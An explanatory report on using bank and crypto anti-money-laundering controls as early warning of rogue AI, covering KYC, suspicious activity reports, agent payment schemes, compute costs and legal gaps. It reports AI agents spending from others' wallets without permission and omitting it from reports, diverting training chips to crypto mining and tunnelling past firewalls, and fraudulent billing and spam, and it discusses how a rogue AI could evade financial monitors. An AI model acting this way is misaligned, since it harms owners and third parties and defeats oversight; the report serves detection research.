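# Monitoring Financial Flows as an Early-Warning System for Rogue AI Activity

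## How payments are monitored today, and how AI agents pay

Monitoring financial flows for rogue AI is a proposed use of the controls that banks, payment firms and governments already run against money laundering and terrorist financing. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. The existing controls are based on the assumption that a person is behind every account, directly or through a company. By late 2026 that assumption is no longer quite accurate, because people and firms also pay through AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as making payments, with little or no human approval of each step.

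### From a new account to an investigator's query

Most countries follow the same basic sequence because they apply the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Thresholds and deadlines vary by country. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 governs the process, and banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN is the American financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives and analyses reports of suspicious transactions.

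Suppose a man opens a checking account at an American bank and tells the bank his wages will go into it. Four months later, forty strangers send him about $300 each within a few days, and he sends the whole $12,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange.

Before opening an account, a bank must take the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, normally a taxpayer number. The federal regulation, published in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, gives the bank "a reasonable time" after opening to compare these details with a passport or driving licence, or with a credit bureau or public database. The bank has to reach a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank can accept the articles of incorporation as proof that the company exists. Under this regulation, it looks into the people with authority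 over the account only if documents and databases have failed to establish the company's identity. A separate rule makes banks identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. FinCEN has already excused banks from repeating that check each time the same company opens another account, and in November 2026 it proposed to make the exemption permanent, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

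All this is part of know your customer (KYC), the duty to identify a customer and understand the expected use of the account. At this stage nobody outside the bank sees the file. The bank compares the name with the government's terrorist lists and keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes. The identification rule does not require the bank to find out whether the man will enter his own payments or have software do it.

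The bank then screens the forty transfers with transaction monitoring, an automated system that raises alerts for human review. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes two types of software. One applies fixed rules, such as a filter for cash payments of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. The other compares an account with its own history, or with similar customers' accounts, and flags departures. The man's account might trigger a rule about many small credits followed by the money leaving quickly in one payment, or it might stand out in a comparison with other wage accounts. Each bank chooses its own filters and thresholds, but must be able to explain them and have them independently tested. Smaller banks may rely on staff who read printed lists of transactions, some daily and some covering a rolling 30 days, so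 an alert can come on the day of the payment or weeks later.

An analyst at the bank opens the alert. She can see what the man said about himself when he joined, his past transactions and whatever is on the open internet, but she usually cannot see his accounts at other banks. Many odd-looking payments have innocent explanations, such as the inheritances, gifts and house sales mentioned in the manual. She writes up her findings and passes them to a compliance officer or a committee, who decides whether to report the activity. FFIEC calls this decision "an inherently subjective judgment". The regulators set no fixed time limit for the review, only a reasonable period that depends on the case. If the bank decides against reporting, it need not record why, as FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators confirmed in an October 2025 FAQ. This saves the banks work, but anyone who later wanted to study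 missed cases might find no record of the reasoning.

If the decision maker suspects a crime, or sees no lawful purpose in the activity, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which many other countries call a suspicious transaction report. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect. This period starts when the review concludes that the activity is suspicious, not when the software raises the alert. For example, if the money arrived on 1 March, a monthly list flagged it on 31 March and the review took two weeks, the 30-day deadline would fall on 14 May, 74 days after the payment. If the activity needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone law enforcement straight away.

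In the report, the bank gives the man's details, ticks one or more categories of suspicious activity and describes what happened in a written narrative, to which it can attach a spreadsheet of transactions. A suspicion that a program rather than a person was running the account would presumably go under "Other", a category regulators want banks to use sparingly. FinCEN also asks banks to include certain key terms from its published warnings in the narrative, which makes it easier to find all the reports on one scheme.

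The bank may not tell the man that it has reported him. It can leave the account open, and law enforcement agencies sometimes ask in writing for it to stay open so that they can watch it. If the transfers continue, a bank that follows FinCEN's suggested timetable sends its next report 150 days after it first detected the facts.

The SAR goes into FinCEN's database, alongside other records such as the reports that banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* reports that 464 federal, state and local agencies have access to its search tool. Their staff ran about 2.5 million searches that year, and some federal agencies that have connected their own systems to the data ran another 61 million. An investigator can filter the results or upload a list of names, addresses and identification numbers at once.

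The report on the man with forty senders may sit in the database until an investigator has some other reason to look up his name. FinCEN sent out only about 540 analytical reports of its own in the year, compared with millions of filings. Criminal investigators at the US tax authority found at least one filing on the main subject in 88.6% of the cases they opened that year, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing. The database therefore works better for looking up known suspects than for early warning.

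Investigators can also query banks. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, FinCEN sends financial institutions the names of people whom an agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or money laundering, and the institutions search their records for matches. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. For accounts abroad, it can ask its counterparts in the Egmont Group, a network of 182 financial intelligence units. These inquiries, too, usually start from an identified person or company, so they are poorly suited to finding a target that has no legal identity.

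### Public ledgers and private names

When the man's $12,000 reaches the cryptocurrency exchange, it enters a system that makes different information visible. A blockchain is a ledger of transfers, and many computers keep matching copies of it. Anyone can read the best-known ones, such as Bitcoin and Ethereum. Each entry shows the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time. An address is a string of characters derived from a secret number called the private key, and whoever has the key can sign transfers out of that address. People can create addresses without giving a name, and a single party can create thousands.

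The ledger is public but pseudonymous. Anyone can follow money from one address to the next within minutes, far sooner than an investigator would see a SAR, but the ledger doesn't show whose money it is. Blockchain analytics is the practice of grouping and tracing addresses to infer who controls them.

The companies that deal with customers collect their names. A wallet is the software or service that keeps the private keys. In a hosted wallet, a company such as a cryptocurrency exchange keeps the keys, and the customer has something much like a bank account. The company identifies the customer and, in the United States, monitors transactions and files SARs as a bank does. In a self-hosted or "unhosted" wallet, the user keeps the keys, and no intermediary company identifies the user or files reports.

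A service that exchanges ordinary money for cryptocurrency is an on-ramp, and one that does the reverse is an off-ramp. Both link bank records to blockchain records. The service knows the customer's name, their bank and any address it sends their coins to. If that address belongs to a self-hosted wallet, the service may not know who owns it, although the coins' movements remain visible on the public blockchain.

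FATF extended the "travel rule", which already applied to bank wires, to cryptocurrency. The rule requires the sender's company to pass identifying details to the recipient's company along with the transfer. According to 21 Analytics, a vendor of compliance software, these details are the names and account numbers of both the sender and the recipient, plus the sender's physical address, national identity number, customer number, or date and place of birth. The companies exchange this information outside the blockchain, so the public can't see it.

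By July 2026, 83% of the jurisdictions FATF surveyed had travel-rule legislation, up from 73% a year before, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Updates Standards on Virtual Assets and VASPs* (2026). But FATF (2026) still found significant gaps in how countries turn their risk assessments into effective measures. The standards also do not explicitly cover transfers between users in which no regulated company takes part, according to AMLBot's *FATF Crypto Travel Rule Explained*. A FATF report on such transfers, summarised in A&O Shearman's *FATF Targeted Report On Stablecoins And Unhosted Wallets*, found that few countries have rules designed for the firms behind stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Most of the new blockchain payment schemes for AI agents use stablecoins.

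The US government has recently decided against collecting more payment records. The American travel rule applies to transfers of $3,000 and above. In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for international transfers and adding cryptocurrency to the text of the regulation; until then, only FinCEN's guidance had covered it (Boucher, Fisch and colleagues, 2020). FinCEN withdrew the plan in late 2026, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. In October 2026 it also dropped another 2020 proposal, on self-custodied wallets, and a planned rule on mixers, services that blend many users' coins to obscure their origin. *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (Pape, 2026) reported that FinCEN cited the administration's deregulatory agenda. A monitoring scheme for rogue AI could not count on US law to produce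 the records these proposals would have required.

### Cards, bank interfaces and wallets for AI agents

An AI agent cannot itself be a customer in this system. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that in conventional finance, software would first have to get through account opening, KYC and screening, and the question of who is liable would have to be settled. An agent that pays by card or bank transfer therefore uses somebody's account, normally that of its principal, the person or firm that it acts for and that is legally responsible for it. Legitimate buying, selling and paying by agents on behalf of people or firms is called agent commerce.

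The card companies have built the most visible products for agent payments. In September 2026 Mastercard launched an option that lets a cardholder give an agent a virtual card, which is a separate card number for use online. The agent can then buy without asking each time, but the cardholder can cap its spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval for each purchase. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes a companion system, Verifiable Intent, that records who authorised the agent and what it was allowed to buy. Mastercard expects the record to help settle disputes. When asked who would be responsible for a purchase outside the instructions, the company referred to Verifiable Intent and did not name anyone.

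Visa was still deploying its equivalent, Visa Intelligent Commerce, that month, though the blockchain firm Alchemy already offered a virtual card for agents that runs on Visa. American Express and Capital One are working on agent payments too, according to PYMNTS's *Cards Make Their Case in an Agentic World* (2026). PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reported in June that Mastercard has also launched a service that lets agents pay one another.

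With a dedicated virtual card, the bank behind the card knows the principal from its own KYC file and should be able to separate the agent's purchases from the cardholder's own. The merchant gets a card number and whatever name and delivery address the order contains. If the scheme passes on the authorisation record, the merchant can also learn that an agent is buying and within what limits. Much of this information is lost when someone lets an agent use an ordinary card number saved in a browser, because the payment then looks to the bank and the merchant like any other online order. Shoppers are cautious so far. Sataua cites a survey of British and American fashion buyers in which 7% would let an assistant buy without approval under conditions set beforehand.

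Agents can also instruct a bank directly through an application programming interface (API), a channel meant for software instead of people. Companies have long used such channels to pay suppliers. In countries with "open banking" rules, private customers can authorise an outside app to start payments from their accounts. The bank sees the customer, the app and the customer's consent, but may not see whether a person or an agent inside the app chose the payment. The payee sees an ordinary transfer from a named account. If a customer gives an agent the online-banking password, the agent's login looks to the bank like the customer's own. Two industry leaders said at a conference in June 2026 that banks had not designed their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

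Stablecoin wallets are a bigger departure from what banks are used to. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the main schemes in *SoK*, a survey of the security of paying agents. The simplest is x402, started by the exchange Coinbase and named after a long-standing web status code, "402 Payment Required". When an agent requests data from a website, the site returns the code with machine-readable payment instructions. The agent then pays from its wallet and repeats the request. It needs no account or earlier billing relationship with the seller. The seller and anyone reading the ledger may learn nothing about the payer beyond the wallet's address. If a company hosts the wallet, however, that company knows who the principal is.

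The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which the payments firm Stripe wrote with the blockchain company Tempo, works along the same lines and was the most mature of the group in early 2026. It can run over different payment systems, so what the seller learns depends on whether the agent pays by card or from a wallet. For services that bill by use, MPP also offers sessions, in which the agent locks up a sum at the start and then signs small vouchers as it uses the service. The vouchers are not recorded individually on the blockchain, so an outside observer may see only a deposit and a settlement even if the agent made a thousand purchases.

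Other schemes were less established. Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating and trading AI agents, runs an Agent Commerce Protocol that holds payment in escrow until a third agent has judged the work, but Mao and colleagues found it in use only on that platform. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which agents first negotiate over a machine-readable description of the payment, had no widely adopted implementation. Ethereum's ERC-8004, a draft standard, would let a program on the blockchain distinguish agents from people. The program cannot do so without such a standard, because a valid signature looks the same whether a person or an agent made it.

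An agent that controls its own private keys is the hardest case for a monitor. OpenClaw, an open-source framework, can give a language model a wallet and direct control of the wallet's keys. Banks and exchanges may not know the wallet exists until money passes through an on-ramp or off-ramp. In lawful use the agent still has a principal, but the wallet doesn't identify that principal and would keep working without one.

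An AI system outside human control would probably need money, if only to pay for computing power. Getting that money would tend to leave records on a public ledger or at firms already required to look for crime. If those records differ enough from those of ordinary customers and lawful AI agents, monitoring them might reveal the system early.

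## Deciding what to look for: four cases and the sums involved

Anyone designing a monitor must first decide which visible activity to look for, because payment records do not show whether an AI system has escaped human control. The obvious candidate is AI-controlled accumulation, the build-up of money or assets that an AI system directs in practice, whoever legally owns them.

AI researchers have treated this ability as a warning sign for some years. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, use money or other resources to get more computing power, and install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new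 machines and improve itself. The definition does not require the AI to be able to break out of its developer's systems, because someone else might leak or steal the weights. A financial monitor might detect the earning and spending, but not the copying.

### Four test cases

An AI could accumulate money in several ways, and a method that detects one may not detect another. The four cases below differ mainly in who owns the money and whether anyone has deceived a bank.

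An *overstepping agent* has a lawful owner but moves money in ways it wasn't authorized to. A company might let an agent pay suppliers and later find that it has also bought extra computing time. The money comes from the owner or from a third party whose credentials the agent has found.

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a small example of the second kind, which OpenAI has disclosed. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Nobody had given it a funded wallet or permission to spend. After failing to get free test tokens, it checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases (sets of words that work like passwords) were already public, found one with enough tokens and paid the fees from it. According to the logs,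 the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the payment out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the payment 91 days later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

The tokens were worth almost nothing, so no financial monitor would have had reason to react. But the delay is a bad sign for banks. OpenAI had a record of the model's reasoning and still took three months, whereas a bank would see only the payment.

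It is unclear whether an overstepping agent's payments amount to a crime. Theft and fraud generally require a person to have intended them, and the principal may not have. The principal is best placed to notice the overstep because it knows what it told the agent to buy, while its bank sees a known customer paying with valid credentials.

In the *ownerless wallet* case, an AI agent has no owner and covers its running costs from cryptocurrency income. Perhaps its operator abandoned it, or somebody copied it onto a rented server and lost track of it. It could collect donations, trade, or sell data through a payment scheme such as x402. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) points out that an AI able to acquire cryptocurrency can in effect acquire resources in general, because cryptocurrency is so easy to swap for goods and services.

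Terminal of Truths, the best-known AI with a fortune in cryptocurrency, had a human behind it. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it on the open-source Llama 70b model and gave it limited autonomy to post on X, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, according to the blockchain analytics firm Arkham (2024). The bot posted obsessively about an invented religion based on a vulgar internet meme, which led to the creation of a token on the same theme, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). On 12 October it published a wallet address to receive GOAT tokens. The cryptocurrency news site Unchained later valued the wallet's contents at roughly $1.4 million in GOAT and $8 million in other tokens, including one called Fartcoin. These figures use market prices, and anyone who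 tried to sell that many tokens at once would probably have received less.

Gifts and a speculative craze alone made the bot rich. An ownerless agent with the same sort of income might break no law. Anyone could see the wallet's balance on the public ledger, but people knew the wallet was linked to an AI only because the bot had published the address. If an agent didn't publish its address, the firms most likely to notice something odd would be an off-ramp where it sold its coins or a company that rented it computing power.

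*Dispersed accounts* are many bank, payment or exchange accounts that one AI runs under other people's identities. Security researchers call such accounts Sybils. The income could come from freelance jobs, scams or false invoices. These accounts almost certainly involve a crime, because opening an account in another person's name deceives the bank even if the money in it is honestly earned. This makes dispersed accounts the closest of the four cases to what banks already look for, but each account can be very small. If the AI split a bill of $23,000 a month across forty accounts, each would need to cover only $575, and a bank that held two of them would have little evidence. The people whose names the AI had used might notice before any bank did.

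Finally, a *front company* has human directors and a proper registration, but an AI controls it in practice. Its money comes from customers or investors, like any other company's. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the website of a small company that operates this way openly. A human opened the accounts, which the AI could not legally do, and gave it a prepaid card with a $100 budget. The AI decides what to sell, what to charge and where to look for customers, and aims to make $10,000 in revenue in 60 days. It had earned nothing by the end of the second day. The company tells its customers that an AI is in charge, and the person who opened the accounts could presumably close them.

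A front company, as the term is used here, is one that hides the AI's role or whose directors have stopped overruling it. The second condition is a matter of degree, since many directors accept their software's recommendations on prices or stock. There may be no crime unless the directors lie to someone. Account-opening checks would find a real company with real owners, and the payments would look the same whether the directors studied the AI's proposals or signed them unread. The directors, their staff and perhaps their accountant could tell the difference.

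### The price of computing power

How much money an AI would need depends on how much hardware it wants to run on. A common yardstick is the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives its median list price for November 2026 as $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 reserved. The newer B200 costs $7.99 an hour on demand. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a lower H100 price of $2.82 an hour, from an index that combines market prices with contract surveys. A typical server holds eight such chips, and a month has about 730 hours, which gives the following monthly costs.

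| Hardware | H100 at $2.82 an hour | H100 at $3.92 an hour | B200 at $7.99 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server (8 chips) | $16,500 | $22,900 | $46,700 |
| 100 servers (800 chips) | $1.65 million | $2.29 million | $4.67 million |
| 10,000 chips | $20.6 million | $28.6 million | $58.3 million |

The figures for 10,000 chips are the roughest. A customer that large would negotiate a price, might have to pass the provider's customer checks, and might not find enough chips. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings in early November.

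An AI could also run on much less than a server. Renting one H100 on demand costs about $2,860 a month, and an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card that can run a small model, costs about $350. The GOAT tokens in the Terminal of Truths wallet would have covered about five years of server rental at $22,900 a month, if someone could have sold them at the quoted price.

Crime could in principle pay for far more. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send money to the wrong account. *Small models, big threats* (2026) puts losses from this fraud at $2.9 billion in 2023. An AI that took 5% of that would have $145 million a year, or about $12 million a month. At the two prices in the table, that would rent between 4,200 and 5,900 H100s.

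That calculation favors the AI. It counts every dollar lost as a dollar the AI can spend, although banks recover some payments and moving stolen money costs something. It also assumes that the AI could win such a share in competition with human criminals. *Small models, big threats* simulated this fraud using a language model to handle the correspondence with about 1,000 employees, but assumed that an attacker already had access to the company's email accounts. The AI would also need accounts to receive the money, which are subject to the ordinary controls against fraud.

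AI agents were much less successful at earning money in a recent test. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, their combined revenue was zero. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and the experimenters voided the invoices. Another, Grok 4.5, collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them so heavily that one complained publicly.

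The trial lasted only three days, and most of the agents chose to sleep for much of it, so the result is weak evidence of what a persistent agent could earn in a year. It does give an idea of running costs. The seven agents spent about $2,800 on access to hosted models, which is roughly $130 per agent per day, or $4,000 a month. Email providers and annoyed recipients reacted before there was any income for a bank to examine.

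A rogue agent's first earnings may be tiny. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents that emailed strangers to ask for $20 and said they would be shut down without it. Some pretended to be children. A company had created these agents, so they were not rogue, but an ownerless agent could begin with payments of the same size.

The sums that matter for early warning are those for a single server or less. A customer spending $28.6 million a month on chips would be easier to spot, because few customers spend that much, but by then the AI might have copies running with several providers, and closing one account would achieve little. A bill of $22,900 a month would be unremarkable for a small software company, and the rent for a single H100 is below the $3,000 at which the American travel rule applies. A monitor that relied on large amounts would miss this stage. Investigators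 of terrorist financing have a similar problem with plots that cost very little.

### Computing power without a payment

Some AI systems may not need to buy computing power, because they already run on somebody else's. This happened during the training of ROME, an agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team's preprint, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident.

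The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts the model's weights according to how well it did. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal parts of the network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations for a blockchain in return for coins. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder.

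The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent started the relevant steps itself, although they were not part of any task. In one instance it opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the firewall's limits on incoming traffic. It had also diverted chips meant for its training to cryptocurrency mining.

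The team explained this as a side effect of reinforcement learning with tools. Its account doesn't identify a wallet or an amount, or establish that the agent had any plan for the coins, so the incident is weak evidence of an AI saving up money for its own purposes. It is more useful as evidence about detection, because network security raised the alert and the team found the cause in its training logs, without using payment records. The mining did raise the team's computing costs, but the team's bank could not have learned from a larger cloud bill who was using the chips.

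The same gap would exist at the AI companies with the most capable models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents used inside such companies plausibly had both the ability and a motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep working without any human knowing. Those agents could divert the company's own chips. Eight H100s would give them $22,900 worth of computing a month at list prices, with no new customer, account or transfer for a bank to examine.

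Financial monitoring could still become useful later, for instance if an AI sold mined coins through an exchange or switched from diverted chips to rented ones. Until then, detection would depend on the hardware's owner, which can compare the work its chips are doing with the work it assigned them.

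## Whether banks may report lawful earning by an AI

A bank that noticed a rogue AI's money might have no legal ground to report it. Lawmakers wrote the reporting duties to catch crime and terrorism, and an AI that collects donations or does honest freelance work may be involved in neither. Among the main legal texts, only the American rule for banks covers transactions that are merely unexplained, and it is unclear how broadly it applies to them.

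### What banks must report

Recommendation 20 of FATF (2012) is the international minimum. Under it, countries should require financial institutions to report promptly when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are the proceeds of crime or relate to terrorist financing. An unusual payment does not trigger this duty unless it makes the bank suspect one or the other.

Under Section 330 of Britain's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, a bank employee commits an offence if she knows or suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that another person is engaged in money laundering and does not report it as soon as practicable. Under Section 340, property is "criminal" only if it represents someone's benefit from a crime and the alleged launderer knows or suspects this. Money that an AI earned lawfully does not meet that definition, whoever controls it.

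Within that limit, the British duty to report is strict. The official notes to the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* describe the "reasonable grounds" wording as a negligence test, so an employee who should have been suspicious but wasn't can be guilty. Since June 2021, prosecutors have not had to prove that anyone planned or carried out laundering, according to Osborne Clarke's *Revised CPS guidance on prosecuting the section 330 failure to disclose offence* (2021). Employees therefore have good reason to report when in doubt, but only if the doubt is about crime.

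The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, published on EUR-Lex, applies from July 2027. Article 69 requires banks to report funds or activities of any amount that they suspect are the proceeds of crime or are related to crime or terrorist financing. Banks must also report suspicions that arise because they could not complete their checks on a customer. They must consider factors such as the size and pattern of transactions, the links between them and how well they fit the customer's profile. Unexplained activity can therefore support a suspicion of crime, but it is not a separate ground for a report.

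The American rule, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions that total at least $5,000. A bank must report a transaction if it suspects that the money comes from crime, or that the transaction is meant to hide such money or evade the Bank Secrecy Act. It must also report a transaction that has "no business or apparent lawful purpose", or that is unusual for the customer, if it knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

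That last ground does not require the bank to suspect any particular crime. But the rule opens with a general duty to report suspicious transactions "relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation", and a cautious lawyer could read those words as a condition for every report. Banks may also report voluntarily, for instance when a transaction is below $5,000, but only if they believe it is relevant to a possible violation. The protection against lawsuits covers disclosures of possible violations and reports made under the rule or some other authority. A bank that told FinCEN it thought an AI was running an account, but knew of no law that anyone had broken, could not be sure of that protection.

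Cryptocurrency exchanges in the United States are generally subject to a similar rule for money services businesses, which applies to transactions of at least $2,000. The eCFR version covers transactions with no apparent lawful purpose but leaves out the wording about what is normal for the customer.

The table shows how each text applies to the four test cases, assuming the bank or exchange sees only the payments and its own customer file.

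| Case | US bank rule | UK Act | EU regulation | FATF Recommendation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstepping agent | Yes, if $5,000 or more is out of character and the bank finds no explanation | Only if the money looks stolen or otherwise criminal | Only if the bank suspects a connection with crime | Only if the money looks stolen or otherwise criminal |
| Ownerless wallet | No bank is involved; an exchange must report a sale only if it sees no lawful purpose or suspects a crime | No, if the income is lawful | Possibly, if an exchange cannot identify the customer and becomes suspicious | No, if the income is lawful |
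| Dispersed accounts | Yes, once linked transactions at one bank reach $5,000 | Yes, at any amount | Yes, at any amount | Yes |
| Front company | Only if the payments do not fit the business | No, unless the bank suspects fraud or another crime | No, unless the bank suspects fraud or another crime | No, unless the bank suspects fraud or another crime |

Dispersed accounts are the easiest case because they use false identities. British law probably covers even honest wages earned under a stolen name, since a "benefit" includes property obtained "in connection with" a crime. However, the Act refers to a *person* engaged in money laundering, and an AI system is not legally a person. If no human knew about the accounts, there would strictly be no launderer to report. In practice, the bank would assume that a human fraudster was behind them and report anyway.

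The American threshold of $5,000 is a more practical obstacle. If forty accounts each spent $575 a month, a bank would have to work out that at least nine of them belonged together to reach that amount in a month.

A front company is the hardest kind of customer to report because everything in the bank's file is true, and a software company that spends $22,900 a month on computing power has an obvious lawful purpose. The payments are not unusual for the account either, because the company may have made them since opening it. Directors who approve whatever an AI proposes may be failing in their duties. British company law requires directors to exercise independent judgment, but a breach is a civil matter and produces no criminal property.

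Ownership rules do not close this gap. Under the EU regulation, a company must name the natural persons who ultimately own or control it. If it can find none, it must explain why and give the details of its senior managers. Directors who act as nominees must disclose who nominated them. A front company could comply with all of this without the register mentioning the AI, because the rules do not provide for a controller that is not a person. In the United States, a final rule of August 2026 permanently exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners to FinCEN, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A bank there has only what the company tells it and what it can check for itself.

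### Who the customer is

American regulations define a customer as a person who opens an account. "Person" includes companies and other bodies with legal personality, which an AI system lacks. When an AI agent operates an account, its principal therefore remains the customer, and the agent has roughly the legal standing of accounting software. FATF's standards also require banks to identify any person who claims to act for a customer, such as an employee with signing rights. Because software is not a person, this rule does not clearly require a bank to find out that an agent exists, let alone which model it runs on.

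Customers' use of AI agents weakens the one American ground for reporting that does not depend on crime, which is that a payment is out of character for the customer and has no reasonable explanation. A bakery might pay the same eight suppliers every month for years, then give an agent access to its account. If the agent begins to pay sixty suppliers in small amounts, often at three in the morning, the payments are out of character, but "we have started using an AI agent" is a reasonable explanation. As more customers use agents, banks will hear that explanation more often, and an overstepping agent's payments will stand out less.

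According to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN and four other US agencies confirmed in September 2026 that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, provided they don't reveal that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists. If an AI agent has overstepped its authority, calling its principal might do more good than filing a SAR. Asking would help less with a front company, because its directors would have an answer ready.

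An ownerless wallet has no customer relationship until it deals with a regulated firm. If a human helper opens the exchange account, the helper is the customer and the exchange has an ordinary customer file. If the AI opens it with a false identity, the exchange can report a suspected fraud. If the wallet holds stablecoins, their issuer may also be involved. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires permitted American issuers to run anti-money-laundering programmes as other financial institutions do, and FinCEN (2026) has left the details to a separate rule. The issuer's role would depend largely on whether it had to monitor wallets whose users were not its direct customers.

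### The precedent of terrorist financing

Reporting law already covers lawfully earned money in one case, the funding of terrorism. Suppose a nurse sends £400 of her salary to a cousin who she knows is buying parts for a bomb. She earned the money honestly, but her bank must report the transfer if it suspects what the money is for. In Britain this duty comes from a separate law, the Terrorism Act 2000.

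FATF began in 1989 as a response to the laundering of drug money and added terrorist financing to its standards in October 2001, after the attacks of September 11. In Britain, according to the notes to the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, Section 330 replaced a duty to report the laundering of drug money with one that covers the proceeds of any crime. Legislators would therefore have precedent for widening the duty again.

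They might, for example, require banks to report funds that they suspect are under the control of an AI system that no entitled person directs. Those terms are hard to define. *Control* could mean that the AI holds the private keys, that it chooses the payments, or that nobody can stop it. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy in agent commerce. At the highest, an agent manages a whole financial operation while humans set only broad goals and limits. A rule triggered by autonomy alone would therefore cover many lawful users.

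A narrower trigger for reporting would be that no entitled person can still cut off the AI's access to the money. This would exclude an openly AI-run company whose human founder can close the accounts. It would cover an ownerless wallet and perhaps a front company whose directors had lost control of the keys, but not one whose directors could overrule the AI and never did. Legislators would also have to decide whether to include small sums and who counts as entitled when, for example, a company goes bankrupt while its agent is still trading.

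The strongest objection to such a rule is that AI control is neither a crime nor easy for a bank to observe. Terrorist financing depends on a person's intention to support an act that is already illegal. Intention is also invisible, but Springlex's *Reporting of suspicions* (2024) shows that the EU's definition allows authorities to infer it from objective facts. Those facts might include a transfer to a known recruiter or the purchase of a one-way ticket to a war zone. Banks also have official lists of terrorists' names. A government could list an escaped AI's wallet addresses too, but somebody would have to find the AI first. Without such a list, a bank would have to infer AI control from timing, speed and payment patterns that lawful agents may share.

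Banks would probably respond to a vague duty by reporting too much, because the penalties for reporting too little can be large. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. A bank that feared a similar fine might report every account that appeared to belong to an agent, and FinCEN would then receive many reports about lawful businesses such as bakeries.

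Legislators could instead make it a crime to knowingly lend one's name, account or company to an AI that is outside anyone's control. The existing duties would then cover the directors of some front companies and people who rent out their accounts. The EU's wording would fit particularly well because it covers activities "related to" crime. Banks would still need some reason to suspect the arrangement, but they have experience looking for dishonest people. The law would still not cover an ownerless wallet with no human helper.

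The severity of a threat has not been enough on its own to make it a ground for reporting. FATF's standards address the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but Recommendation 20 mentions only crime and terrorist financing. Advocates of a rule for AI would have to explain why lawful AI income needs its own reporting ground when nuclear proliferation doesn't have one.

### Reports that need no suspicion

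Some reports require no judgment. An American bank must report cash transactions above $10,000 even when it has no doubts about the customer. Under the EU regulation, dealers must report private sales of cars for €250,000 or more, and of boats and aircraft for €7.5 million or more.

FinCEN can also demand extra reports for a limited time and place through a geographic targeting order. The current order for the southwest border, which runs until 1 March 2027, requires money services businesses to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. When FinCEN reissued it in September 2026, it dropped California and Arizona and narrowed the order from whole counties to particular zip codes in Texas and New Mexico, according to Morrison Foerster. Another order, in Minnesota, concerns public benefits fraud.

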